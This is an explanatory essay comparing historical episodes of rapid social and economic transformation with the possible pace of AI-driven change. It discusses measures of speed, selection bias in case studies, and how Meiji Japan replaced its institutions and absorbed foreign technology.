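# Historical episodes of rapid transformation and how societies coped

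## The episodes compared and why AI has revived interest in them

A rapid transformation is a change in how most people work or live, or in how a state governs them, that a society completes within about one working life, roughly forty years. Most large changes have been slower. Britain took well over a century to move from farm work to factory and office work. South Korea made a comparable change in a generation, so a child born in a farming village there in 1950 could retire from a company that made computer chips.

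When a change takes a century, parents mostly keep their old trades while their children take up the new ones. A change that takes thirty years falls within a single working life, so the same people have to change trade, town and habits in mid-career. R Street, an American think tank, uses two invented lives to distinguish ordinary change from deeper change. Thomas lives from 1865 to 1945, and Mary lives in more recent decades. Both see plenty of upheaval, but on R Street's account only Thomas's years reshaped the underlying structures of the economy, culture and society.

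Ten episodes make up the comparison, in rough order of date:

- British cities, about 1840 to 1900: town councils built the water mains and sewers that industrial growth had long outrun.
- Meiji Japan, 1868 to 1912: a new government abolished the feudal domains and built an army, schools and factories on Western models.
- The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940: the state forced peasants into collective farms and poured labour and grain into heavy industry.
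- The United States, 1940 to 1945: car plants and shipyards switched to bombers, tanks and cargo ships.
- Western Europe and Japan, 1945 to about 1973: war-damaged economies rebuilt and took up American methods of mass production.
- The Gulf states, from about 1950: oil revenue paid for cities, hospitals and public jobs in places that had lived on pearls, herding and trade.
- South Korea and Taiwan, about 1960 to 1990: poor farming countries became exporters of manufactured goods.
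- Rich democracies, from about 1970: opinion on religion, women's work and same-sex relationships moved as younger people replaced older ones.
- China, from 1978: hundreds of millions of people moved from villages to cities.
- COVID-19 vaccines, 2020: developers went from a published viral genome to an authorised vaccine in under a year.

Some of these episodes do not fit the definition well. The vaccines did not permanently change how most people work or live, but they are included as the clearest recent case of a technology moving quickly from the laboratory to the public. Generational change is slow, but it is a useful baseline because it is roughly the pace at which a society's opinions move when hardly anyone changes their mind. The British cities are included because they responded late. Industry transformed them within a few decades, but many did not get water and sewer pipes until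 a generation or more after the people arrived.

### A century in a decade

Historians have long studied most of these episodes, and people trying to think about artificial intelligence have more recently taken an interest in them. RAND (2025), an American policy research organisation, published the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop in Washington that combined history with "backcasting", in which participants imagine a good future and work out the path that led there. The organisers added the history because they feared that the changes AI makes possible might be too large to imagine without help.

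*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the boldest claim about speed. It argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper's early-2025 estimate was that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models rose 2.5-fold and the models became ten times more efficient to run. Once AI supplies as much research effort as people do, the total therefore starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

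Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate one another's work when they work in parallel. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in total research effort. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten, to 10,000, because experiments take time and laboratories cost money. In their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs stop growing, research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not".

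The weakest part of the argument is the factor of ten, which is an assumption that the conclusion depends on. If a drug trial needs two years of watching patients, a millionfold increase in thinking would shorten the planning and analysis but not the two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply the whole century of progress even if medicine stood still. Recent events are consistent with rapid progress in mathematics. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and independent mathematicians confirmed the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof a day after the announcement. But a century of mathematics in a decade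 would not by itself be a rapid transformation in the sense used here. Somebody has to turn it into something that changes how most people work or live, and the pipes, factories and vaccines in the list above all had to be physically made and put in place.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, between 1925 and 1935. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the thirteen days in 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

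Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the missile crisis negotiations and later wrote that if the government had had only twenty-four hours to decide, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. This is one participant's firsthand recollection. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They failed to persuade it in the eight weeks before Hiroshima, and in the replay they would have only five and a half days.

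### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a danger that comes from unequal speeds, which they call asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up equally, nothing would really change, since the same events would follow in the same order and everyone would have the same relative time to think. But when technology gets faster, people still need to sleep, talk and learn, and parliaments and courts keep their calendars. Relative to technology, people slow down. In the second version of their thought experiment, the twentieth century runs at its normal speed, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the usual waking time.

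The same calculation applies to institutions. At ten times the speed, a president's four-year term would span forty years' worth of technological change, about as much as from 1925 to 1965. A lawsuit that took two years would concern a product twenty years out of date by the time it was decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the meeting to consider emergency authorisation for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the American drug regulator must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

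History can partly show how rigid institutions are. The Meiji government replaced most of Japan's institutions in about two decades, and the wartime US government rewrote the rules of American industry in a couple of years. Most British town councils responded slowly to cholera. Institutions have therefore varied a great deal in how much they could speed up, though the thought experiment treats their inability to do so as close to fixed. Much of the interest of the ten episodes lies in why they varied.

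There is a separate dispute about whether the past is a guide to AI's spread. An International Monetary Fund magazine article (IMF, 2025) accepts that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but warns that, judging by the historical record, its full economic effect will take time. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* lays out the opposing case. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, far faster than earlier technologies, and AI systems capable enough to clear the obstacles to their own use might not follow the old pattern. The user numbers are weak evidence, because signing up for a chatbot takes minutes, while reorganising a factory around electric motors took years. The stronger argument for a fast spread is that AI might do the work of putting itself to use,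 which no past technology could do.

### Four economic terms

GDP per head is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?*, the world average in 1950 was $3,300, in 2011 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. By 2016 it was 4.4 times as high. Over the same period, GDP per head rose 32-fold in South Korea, 30-fold in Taiwan and 16-fold in China.

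Money measures of economic growth represent things people can use. Our World in Data's *What is economic growth?* (2021) gives the example of books. A scribe needed about eight months of daily work to copy one Bible. After Gutenberg, a worker could produce several books a day, and the price of a book fell from months of wages to hours. The measure is imperfect because statisticians have to decide whether to count things like soup made at home from garden tomatoes, and an average doesn't show who received the gains.

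The frontier is the most productive technology and practice in use anywhere at a given time, and the countries that use it. In 1455 the frontier in bookmaking was Gutenberg's workshop in Mainz. Catch-up growth is the growth a poorer country achieves by adopting technology and institutions that already exist at the frontier. William Caxton was catching up when he brought the existing technology of printing to England in 1476, and so is a family whose first phone is a mobile. Catch-up growth can be very fast while there are still technology and institutions to copy. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, recounts how Western Europe grew quickly after 1945 by adopting American mass production and had used up that backlog by the 1970s. Most of the ten episodes are catch-up growth, whereas AI would be change at the frontier, which limits what we can infer about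 AI from them.

Structural transformation is the movement of workers and output from farming into industry and services. In one family, a grandfather might have ploughed, his daughter worked in a textile mill and his granddaughter become a nurse. Our World in Data's *Structural transformation* (2017) shows that countries made this shift at very different times. Manufacturing already made up over 30 percent of the British economy in the first half of the nineteenth century. The United States passed that mark only near the century's end, and South Korea was still largely agrarian in the 1960s. Farm output can keep rising during the shift, as it did in Sweden until 1931 while farming's share of workers fell.

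### The selection problem

Famous transformations are famous mostly because they ended in growth, which makes them poor evidence about what causes growth. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the standard demonstration in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She explains that scholars trying to explain fast growth in poor countries kept studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. The governments of all five kept unions weak or under control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow.

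Geddes tested the theory that repressing labour speeds growth on countries that had not been chosen for their success. She scored each developing country from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the differences in growth, as the theory would suggest. But East Asia grew unusually fast, so choosing the region was nearly the same as choosing countries for their fast growth. Across the wider group the figure fell to 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones.

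She cautioned that comparing two variables cannot prove that repression never helps, because other differences between countries might hide an effect. But the comparison does show that the five success stories could not support the claim scholars had based on them. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, add that the bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their chosen cases.

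The ten episodes are a biased sample because most of them are success stories, at least in income. In 1950 Bolivia, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo were about as poor as Taiwan, but they did not go on to grow as it did. Qing China and the Ottoman Empire both tried to modernise in the nineteenth century, borrowing foreign weapons and institutions as Japan did, and both empires had fallen by 1922. An explanation of Meiji Japan's success is inadequate if it applies equally well to them. Adding every country that exists today does not fully solve the problem, because, as Waldner and Smith point out in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, such datasets leave out the states that did not survive. If oil helped decide which small territories became or stayed independent, then it also shaped the sample used to compare today's oil states with other states.

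Each episode also happened only once, so judging a policy's effect requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. To work out whether collectivisation sped up Soviet industry, for example, a historian has to estimate how industry would have developed without it, by extending the earlier trend, using a similar country as a comparison, or running an economic model. Two careful historians can agree on what happened but choose different methods and so disagree about whether a policy helped at all.

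### What counts as coping

A society can cope well with rapid change in one respect and terribly in another, so "coping" needs several measures. The most basic is survival, meaning how many people died who would otherwise have lived. Health covers illness and the condition of survivors. Income covers both the average gain and how gains were shared. Political order is whether the state avoided collapse, civil war or a coup. Freedom is whether people could speak, organise, move and choose their rulers.

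Economic growth, survival and political freedom need separate verdicts because they often do not improve together. Soviet industrial output rose steeply in the same years that famine killed millions of peasants. South Korea's income multiplied under military-backed governments that jailed their opponents, and voters did not directly elect a president again until 1987. In Taiwan, the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 13 percent of those born in 1950 to half a percent now, and the island was under martial law for much of that improvement. A single score would require deciding how much growth makes up for a death in a famine, and there is no rate for converting one into the other.

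## How to measure the speed of a transformation

Economic historians mostly use five measures of how fast a society changed: growth of GDP per head, the share of workers leaving farming, the share of people living in towns, the movement of jobs between occupations, and the time a new technology takes to arrive. These measures don't always agree. Meiji Japan is one of the slowest episodes in the comparison by GDP growth, even though its political reforms were fast.

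### Growth and doubling time

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at that rate. The doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. (The 70 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.) At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years, or roughly once in a working life. At 7 percent it doubles every ten years, so someone who starts work at twenty and retires at sixty sees average income rise sixteen-fold.

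Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012) report in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* that Soviet GDP per head rose by 80 percent between 1928 and 1940. That is average compound growth of 5 percent a year, a rate that doubles GDP per head in 14 years.

The same arithmetic turns "a century of progress in a decade" into a growth rate. Income per head in the richest countries has grown at a little under 2 percent a year for a long time. A hundred years of 2 percent growth multiplies income about 7.2 times. Squeezing that into ten years takes growth of about 22 percent a year, with income doubling every three and a half years. (The rule of 70 gives 3.2, because it runs slightly short at such high rates.)

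This calculation assumes that technology and output move together, which probably overstates how fast output would grow. Suppose laboratories produced a century's worth of inventions in ten years, but builders, manufacturers and hospitals needed forty years to put them to use. Output would then grow at about 5 percent a year, no faster than the Soviet economy did in the 1930s.

GDP figures for the older episodes are reconstructions. The standard set comes from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Its latest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. In Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), the project warns that no official statistics fully cover the parts of GDP before 1900, so scholars often infer income from wages and the size of towns. Bolt and van Zanden,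 who run the project, grade the estimates from 1 (an official statistical agency's work) to 4 (guesses from proxies), and they call these grades subjective. Every region gets a 1 from 1950 onwards, while East Asia in 1870 and Eastern Europe in 1920 get a 3.

Even when the quantities are reliable, you have to choose prices to add them up. Historians generally trust the Soviet quantities but not the Soviet prices, so Cheremukhin and colleagues value Soviet output at 1913 prices. This probably overstates growth. Machines were scarce and expensive in Russia in 1913, so 1913 prices give a lot of weight to the goods whose output rose most. Electricity output rose ninefold and machine tool output twentyfold.

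China has the opposite problem. Its official growth rates since 1950 are so high that working backwards from modern income gives incomes in the early 1950s well below what a person needs to stay alive. The Maddison Project therefore uses lower growth rates that the economist Harry Wu reconstructed.

### Workers leaving farming

The share of workers in farming is a direct measure of structural transformation. In the Soviet Union it fell from 74 percent in 1928 to 54 percent in 1940, or about 17 percentage points a decade. In the United States it fell from just over 40 percent in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970, or about 4 points a decade. By this measure, the Soviet transformation was about four times as fast.

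The decline can also be measured in proportion to the farmers who remained, instead of in percentage points. The Soviet farm share shrank by about 23 percent a decade and the American one by 20 to 25 percent, so by this measure the two countries changed at about the same speed. Both measures are correct. The Soviet Union started with many more farmers, so the same proportional decline moved far more people.

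Percentage points are the better guide to upheaval because they measure the share of the whole workforce that had to find other work. Comparisons are also fairer between countries at the same stage. The United States had about three-quarters of its workers on farms around 1800, and took about sixty years, until roughly 1860, to bring that share down to the mid-fifties in percentage terms. The Soviet Union made the same shift in twelve years.

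The farm share is of little use once almost everyone has left farming, as in the United States since 1970. It also doesn't show how people left. A farmer's daughter who takes a factory job at sixteen lowers it just as much as a fifty-year-old farmer whom the police drive off the land. Many people also work both on and off farms, which makes the share hard to measure. Cheremukhin and colleagues, for example, had to assume that Russian peasants spent a tenth of their time on seasonal jobs outside farming.

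### The urban share

The urban share is the percentage of people who live in towns and cities. Its rise reflects a growing need for urban housing, clean water and schools that income does not measure, since people need these as soon as they move to a town. The Soviet censuses of 1926 and 1939 put the urban share at 18 percent and 33 percent, a rise of about 12 points a decade, although historians regard the 1939 census as unreliable.

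The main trouble with using urbanisation to measure speed is that governments decide what counts as a town. Between 1950 and 1955, the share of Japanese people living in officially designated cities rose from about 37 percent to 56 percent. Most of the new city-dwellers had not moved. The government had reclassified them by merging their villages with neighbouring towns.

The urban share can also hide how crowded cities are getting. If a country's population doubles while its urban share stays at 30 percent, its cities have to fit in twice as many people.

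### Occupational churn

Farming is one occupation among many, and a society can be in upheaval without anyone leaving a farm. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, built a broader measure that they call churn. They sort all American workers into 20 occupation groups and calculate what share of all jobs each group holds at the start and end of a decade. Then they add up the changes, counting falls as positive numbers:

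churn = Σ | share at the end − share at the start |

Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 percent of employment in 2012 to 9.1 percent in 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the churn figure. Business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4 points. Every job that switches groups counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so half the churn figure is the minimum share of jobs that changed group.

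By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the calmest period since 1880, and 1940 to 1970 was the most turbulent. Over those thirty turbulent years, farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's share fell from 15 percent to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. The recent calm is striking given how worried people were about automation in the 2010s, when a much-cited study estimated that computers could soon take over nearly half of American jobs.

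Deming and colleagues repeat the finding in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), but they also see signs that the period of low churn has ended. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s. Extending the window to 2022 made it higher than in any period since the 1970s, and extending it to 2024 raised it slightly more. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 percent of employment in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023, while STEM jobs grew from 6.5 percent in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.

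Some of this apparent acceleration must come from comparing a fourteen-year total with ten-year ones, since a steady trend produces more change over a longer period. The pandemic also falls inside the fourteen-year window, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether its effects will last.

In October 2025 researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, compared how fast the mix of American jobs changed over periods of equal length. They set the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 beside 33-month periods that began when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix changed a little faster in the ChatGPT period, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT came out. AI systems have improved a great deal since the study, so it is mainly evidence about the early years of chatbots.

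Churn doesn't measure changes within an occupation, such as secretaries going from typing letters in 1970 to managing calendars and spreadsheets in 2000. It also doesn't measure whether workers had to move. As Deming and colleagues point out, leaving farming in the 1880s usually meant leaving home too, unlike switching from shop work to driving a delivery van.

### Adoption lags

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its use in a given country. In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 45 years, but lags have become much shorter. The average country's lag was more than a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the income gap between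 rich and poor countries.

A technology can take decades to spread after it arrives. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and twenty years later only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting. In the early 1920s about half of American factory capacity still ran without electricity. Recording only whether a country has adopted electricity would treat a country with one power station the same as a country with a socket in every room.

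In a 2018 study, Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, separated how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. They plotted the use of 25 technologies in each country over time. If a country's curve has the same shape as the leader's but starts later, the delay is an adoption lag. If the curve is lower even after allowing for the late start, the country is using the technology less intensively. They found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged, while the gap in intensity of use has widened. They estimate that late arrival did much to drive incomes apart in the nineteenth century, and that the gap in intensity did so in the twentieth.

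Both quantities depend on the assumption that the curves share a shape, because for most countries nobody recorded when the first tractor arrived. The distinction is still useful. The rush to sign up for ChatGPT is evidence of fast arrival, but output depends on how intensively workers and firms use AI.

### The national episodes side by side

The table's GDP figures come from the Maddison Project's 2020 release, which Bolt and van Zanden (2025) have since updated in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. These figures cover selected years, so some spans fit the episodes only loosely. The Soviet farm shares come from Cheremukhin and colleagues and the American ones from Deming and colleagues. The other farm and urban shares come from censuses, labour surveys and United Nations estimates. Definitions vary between countries, so a difference of one or two percentage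 points a decade means little.

| Country and years for GDP | GDP per head multiplied by | Growth a year | Doubling time | Farm share of workers, % (points lost a decade) | Urban share, % (points gained a decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870–1973 (for comparison) | 5.5 | 1.7% | 41 years | 40 to 3, 1880–1970 (4) | 28 to 74, 1880–1970 (5) |
| Britain, 1850–1913 | 1.9 | 1.0% | 70 years | 22 to 8, 1851–1911 (2) | 50 to 78, 1851–1911, England and Wales (5) |
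| Meiji Japan, 1870–1913 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 70 years | about 70 to 60 (2) | no comparable series |
| Soviet Union, 1929–1937 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12 years | 74 to 54, 1928–1940 (17) | 18 to 33, 1926–1939 (12) |
| Italy, 1950–1973 | 3.0 | 4.9% | 14 years | 42 to 17, 1951–1971 (12) | 54 to 64, 1950–1970 (5) |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 6.0 | 8.1% | 9 years | 48 to 14, 1950–1975 (14) | distorted by mergers |
| South Korea, 1960–1995 | 12.3 | 7.4% | 9 years | 63 to 12, 1963–1995 (16) | 28 to 78, 1960–1995 (14) |
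| China, 1973–2018 | 8.7 | 4.9% | 14 years | 71 to 26, 1978–2018 (11) | 18 to 60, 1978–2018 (10) |

Italy represents Western Europe. Taiwan's GDP per head rose 30-fold between 1950 and 2016, which is 5.3 percent a year, or a doubling every 13 years. The comparison excludes the Gulf states because their GDP per head rises and falls with the price of oil. It also excludes the American war economy, because five years of GDP made up largely of bombers and cargo ships is hard to compare with the other episodes.

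South Korea lost farm workers almost as fast as the Soviet Union did, and for more than thirty years instead of twelve. Postwar Japan was not far behind. Neither South Korea nor Japan had a famine, so the speed at which people left the land cannot by itself explain why the Soviet case was so deadly, and the explanation has to lie in how they left.

None of the growth rates is close to 22 percent. Postwar Japan grew fastest, at 8 percent, and it was catching up with existing technology.

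The figures for Meiji Japan need the most caution. Maddison's 2007 estimates put income growth at about 1.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. Scholars have since rebuilt the Japanese series, which now gives 1.0 percent. On the new figures, Japan grew slightly faster than Britain (0.8 percent) and fell further behind the United States. If the episode counts as rapid, it must be for some reason other than income growth.

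### What GDP leaves out

Meiji Japan was changing fast in ways GDP does not count. When the government took away the hereditary pay of the samurai, the country's warrior class, it ended a social order that had lasted for centuries. In national accounts, this was mostly a transfer of money from one group to another, which GDP excludes.

Health can also change independently of income. When a city lays water pipes, GDP includes the cost of the pipes and the wages of the workers who lay them, but not the children saved from cholera. Mass death can even raise GDP per head, because output is divided only by the number of people still alive. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that the Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed 7 million people, and GDP per head for 1940 leaves them out.

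Growth in GDP per head can also miss large shifts in power. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and the Philippines, and conquest and disease had destroyed whole societies. Yet on Maddison's estimates, world GDP per head had risen by only about 9 percent since 1500. Something similar could happen with AI if a government or company gained decisive military or political strength from it before offices and factories had reorganised enough to raise output.

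GDP can also overstate how much has changed. A woman who cooks and looks after children at home adds nothing to GDP, but if she takes a paid job in a canteen and pays a neighbour to mind the children, both wages count. When women move into paid work, some of the measured growth therefore comes from work that people were already doing unpaid.

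## How Meiji Japan replaced its institutions and absorbed foreign technology

Meiji Japan's institutions changed faster than its income. In 1867 Japan had 250 to 300 domains, each under a hereditary lord, or daimyo, with his own soldiers and taxes. The strongest lord, the shogun, controlled foreign relations, and the emperor had almost no power. The law tied people to the class of their birth, so a farmer's son could not freely become a merchant. By 1890 Japan had a central government, a conscript army, a uniform land tax, compulsory schooling and an elected lower house of parliament.

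### From the Restoration to the constitution

The shogun's authority crumbled after American warships arrived in 1853. In treaties signed over the next few years, Japan opened ports and gave up control of its tariffs and the right to try Western citizens in its courts. Many samurai saw this as surrender. They also knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42.

The opposition came mainly from two south-western domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains why reformers already had influence there. Many domains paid more samurai than their rice taxes could support. A few, including Satsuma and Chōshū, turned to sugar, shipping and other trade, and their lords needed capable officials to run the new ventures. Some of those officials were low-ranking samurai, whom the old hierarchy had kept out of high office.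 By the 1860s such men controlled policy in both domains and had Western weapons.

In January 1868 they seized the imperial court and proclaimed that power had returned to the fifteen-year-old emperor, which is why historians call the event the Meiji Restoration. The civil war that followed lasted about a year and a half and killed roughly 8,000 people.

The new leaders abolished the domains in 1871. They expected the lords to resist, so they first put troops from the Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa domains under the court's command. Every lord complied. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years' worth. The government let the lords keep their private fortunes, gave them pensions and noble titles, and relieved them of the near-bankrupt domains.

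The next reforms reached ordinary households. In 1872 the government made elementary school compulsory, though two years later only 40 percent of eligible boys and 15 percent of girls attended. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on arms. The same year it began to replace the lords' levies on the harvest with a tax of 3 percent of the value of the land, so that its income no longer fell when the harvest did. Officials first had to establish who owned every plot and what it was worth, which took until 1878. Between 1871 and 1873, people also gained the right to choose their occupation, sell land and enter trades that guilds had closed to newcomers (Machikita and Okazaki 2019, *Transition to a Modern Regime and Change in Plant Lifecycles*).

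The samurai were harder to deal with than the lords. There were about 400,000 samurai households, close to 5 percent of the population, and their hereditary stipends made up more than 30 percent of state spending. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds, graded by rank. Most families could not live on the interest. Four major revolts broke out within a year. In the last and largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai followed Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the Restoration. The new conscript army had defeated them by September, and no samurai revolt of that size followed.

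The government replaced most of Japan's institutions before it adopted a constitution in 1889 and held its first national election. The constitution left sovereignty with the emperor and created a parliament, the Diet, which first met in November 1890. About 1 percent of the population could vote.

### Elite redeployment

A samurai stipend was a rent, meaning income from owning or controlling something, with little work. A government that abolishes rents makes enemies of people who know how to organise and fight. Many authoritarian governments therefore buy these people off by letting them keep their old rents or granting them new ones. That keeps the peace, but it uses up money and offices that a reforming government needs.

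Yamada argues that the Meiji leaders avoided this choice through "elite redeployment". They ended the old privileges permanently, then found new positions for the former lords and samurai who had capital or skills. Unlike someone paid to stay quiet, a redeployed samurai had to earn his pay by teaching a class or administering a district. The government was also selective, since it needed to win over the people who could have led a revolt but not most of the others.

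About 30 percent of former samurai found work in the new state, and at first they held nearly 80 percent of its jobs. Others opened private schools, most of which the state later took over. The former lords put their fortunes into the Fifteenth National Bank, which opened in 1877 and financed railways and textile mills. Japan badly needed that money because merchants were wary of the new industries and the government feared that foreign loans would lead to foreign control.

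The government also lent money to samurai who wanted to go into business. A survey of 342 of these state-supported projects classed 46 percent as financial successes, 19 percent as failures and 35 percent as mixed. Yamada counts even the failures as useful because they kept people occupied until a collective revolt was no longer possible, which would make some of the loans a cheaper way of paying samurai not to revolt.

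By one estimate, a little over half of samurai households eventually earned an income from state jobs or business. Many of the rest, who had neither capital nor administrative skill, became poor. They had lost their natural leaders to the new order, and men from different domains were not used to acting together. The government also courted landowning farmers by giving them secure title to their land and, in 1877, cutting the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent, partly to stop them from backing the rebels.

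Japan's experience alone cannot show that redeployment kept the peace, because the government also had a better-equipped army and the lords were glad to be rid of their debts. But a similar shock in China supports part of the argument. For more than 1,300 years, China's rulers had recruited officials by examination, with a quota for each area at the entry level. In September 1905 the ruling Qing dynasty abolished the exam and adopted a system that China Data Lab's *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?* describes as less transparent.

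Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, compared 262 Chinese prefectures after the civil service exam was abolished. Where exam quotas had been larger relative to population, more young men lost the career they had been preparing for. People in those prefectures were more likely to join the revolutionary movement, and more uprisings broke out there in 1911, when the revolution that ended the dynasty began. The pattern held when Bai and Jia used the number of small rivers in each prefecture to predict its quota. This is good evidence that a state takes a serious risk when it shuts out a trained elite, but it doesn't show that new jobs would have removed the risk.

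### Making foreign knowledge readable

Redeployment helps explain how the government survived, but Japanese firms still had to learn to use foreign machines. In the 1850s the lord of Satsuma acquired an English book on cotton spinning. His adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu read Dutch but not English, so the lord sent the book to Nagasaki, where translators took a year to put it into Dutch. Satsuma's mill, the first modern one in Japan, opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

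Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, use this history to show how language could delay the adoption of technology. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

Few technical books existed in Japanese, and the language had no words for "steam engine" or "telegraph". If every translator invented his own terms, a reader who had learned the vocabulary of one book could not follow the next. Publishers had little reason to pay to develop shared terms, because anyone could paraphrase a translation and sell the result.

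The state took on the work of translation. Soon after the American ships arrived, the shogun's government founded an Institute of Barbarian Books, which produced a pocket English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger dictionary, with many technical terms, followed in 1871. Translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Japanese had gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, and it gained more than 1,000 a year after the 1871 dictionary.

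The Japanese translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 they had translated 608. Government employees made up 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese, including original works, grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, because some skills, such as a master spinner's hand movements, cannot be fully written down.

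To test whether readable knowledge helped industry, Juhász and colleagues had to measure how much each industry could learn from Britain. They collected 460 English-language technical manuals, sorted them by industry, and compared their vocabulary with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A computer turned each set of texts into a long list of word frequencies, giving more weight to distinctive words. The score for an industry is the cosine of the angle between its list, M, and the patents' list, P:

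relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

The score is 0 if the two sets of texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while spices, charcoal and lead scored below 0.01. Because the score uses no Japanese data, it cannot simply reflect which industries Japanese officials favoured.

They then compared the scores with export growth in 71 Japanese industries between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. For each standard deviation of extra relevance (roughly the typical gap between an industry and the average), exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity 1.2 points faster. Over 25 years, the export gap would make one industry's exports grow more than ten times as much as another's. Relevance explained only about 11 percent of the differences in export growth between industries, so other factors mattered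 a great deal too.

The timing is the most persuasive evidence. In 1883, fifteen years after the Restoration, manufactures were only about a fifth of Japan's exports. Their share tripled by 1896 and then stayed around 60 percent until the Second World War. From 1875 to 1880, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn from Britain, as in much of the poor world. Around 1890, after the surge in technical books, exports from those industries began to grow faster than others, and the pattern was statistically clear by 1895. It never appeared in other poor countries, but it did in countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages.

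The test shows that Japanese industries began to benefit from British technology around 1890, but it is weaker evidence that books were the reason, because new engineers and imported machines would also have favoured the industries with high scores. British teachers at the Imperial College of Engineering, which opened in the 1870s, had been training engineers in English, and by the 1890s cotton mills with a college-educated engineer were more productive than those without one.

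Japan was the only poor country that translated on this scale, so no second case can separate these explanations. Juhász and colleagues call readable technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient for industrial growth. They point out that China published tens of thousands of technical books under Mao without sustained growth.

### What investors and income figures show

Foreign investors took little notice of most formal reforms. *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2000) tracks Japanese government bonds in London from 1870 to 1914 to see whether buyers accepted a lower return after each reform, which would mean they thought the loans had become safer. Most new institutions, including the central bank and the constitution, had no immediate effect. The gold standard of 1897, which fixed the yen's value in gold, did reduce borrowing costs, as did victory over Russia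 in 1905.

Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier (2008), in *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?*, dispute that the gold standard lowered Japan's borrowing costs. Using a fuller set of bonds, they found no fall in either London or Tokyo after 1897, although trade increased.

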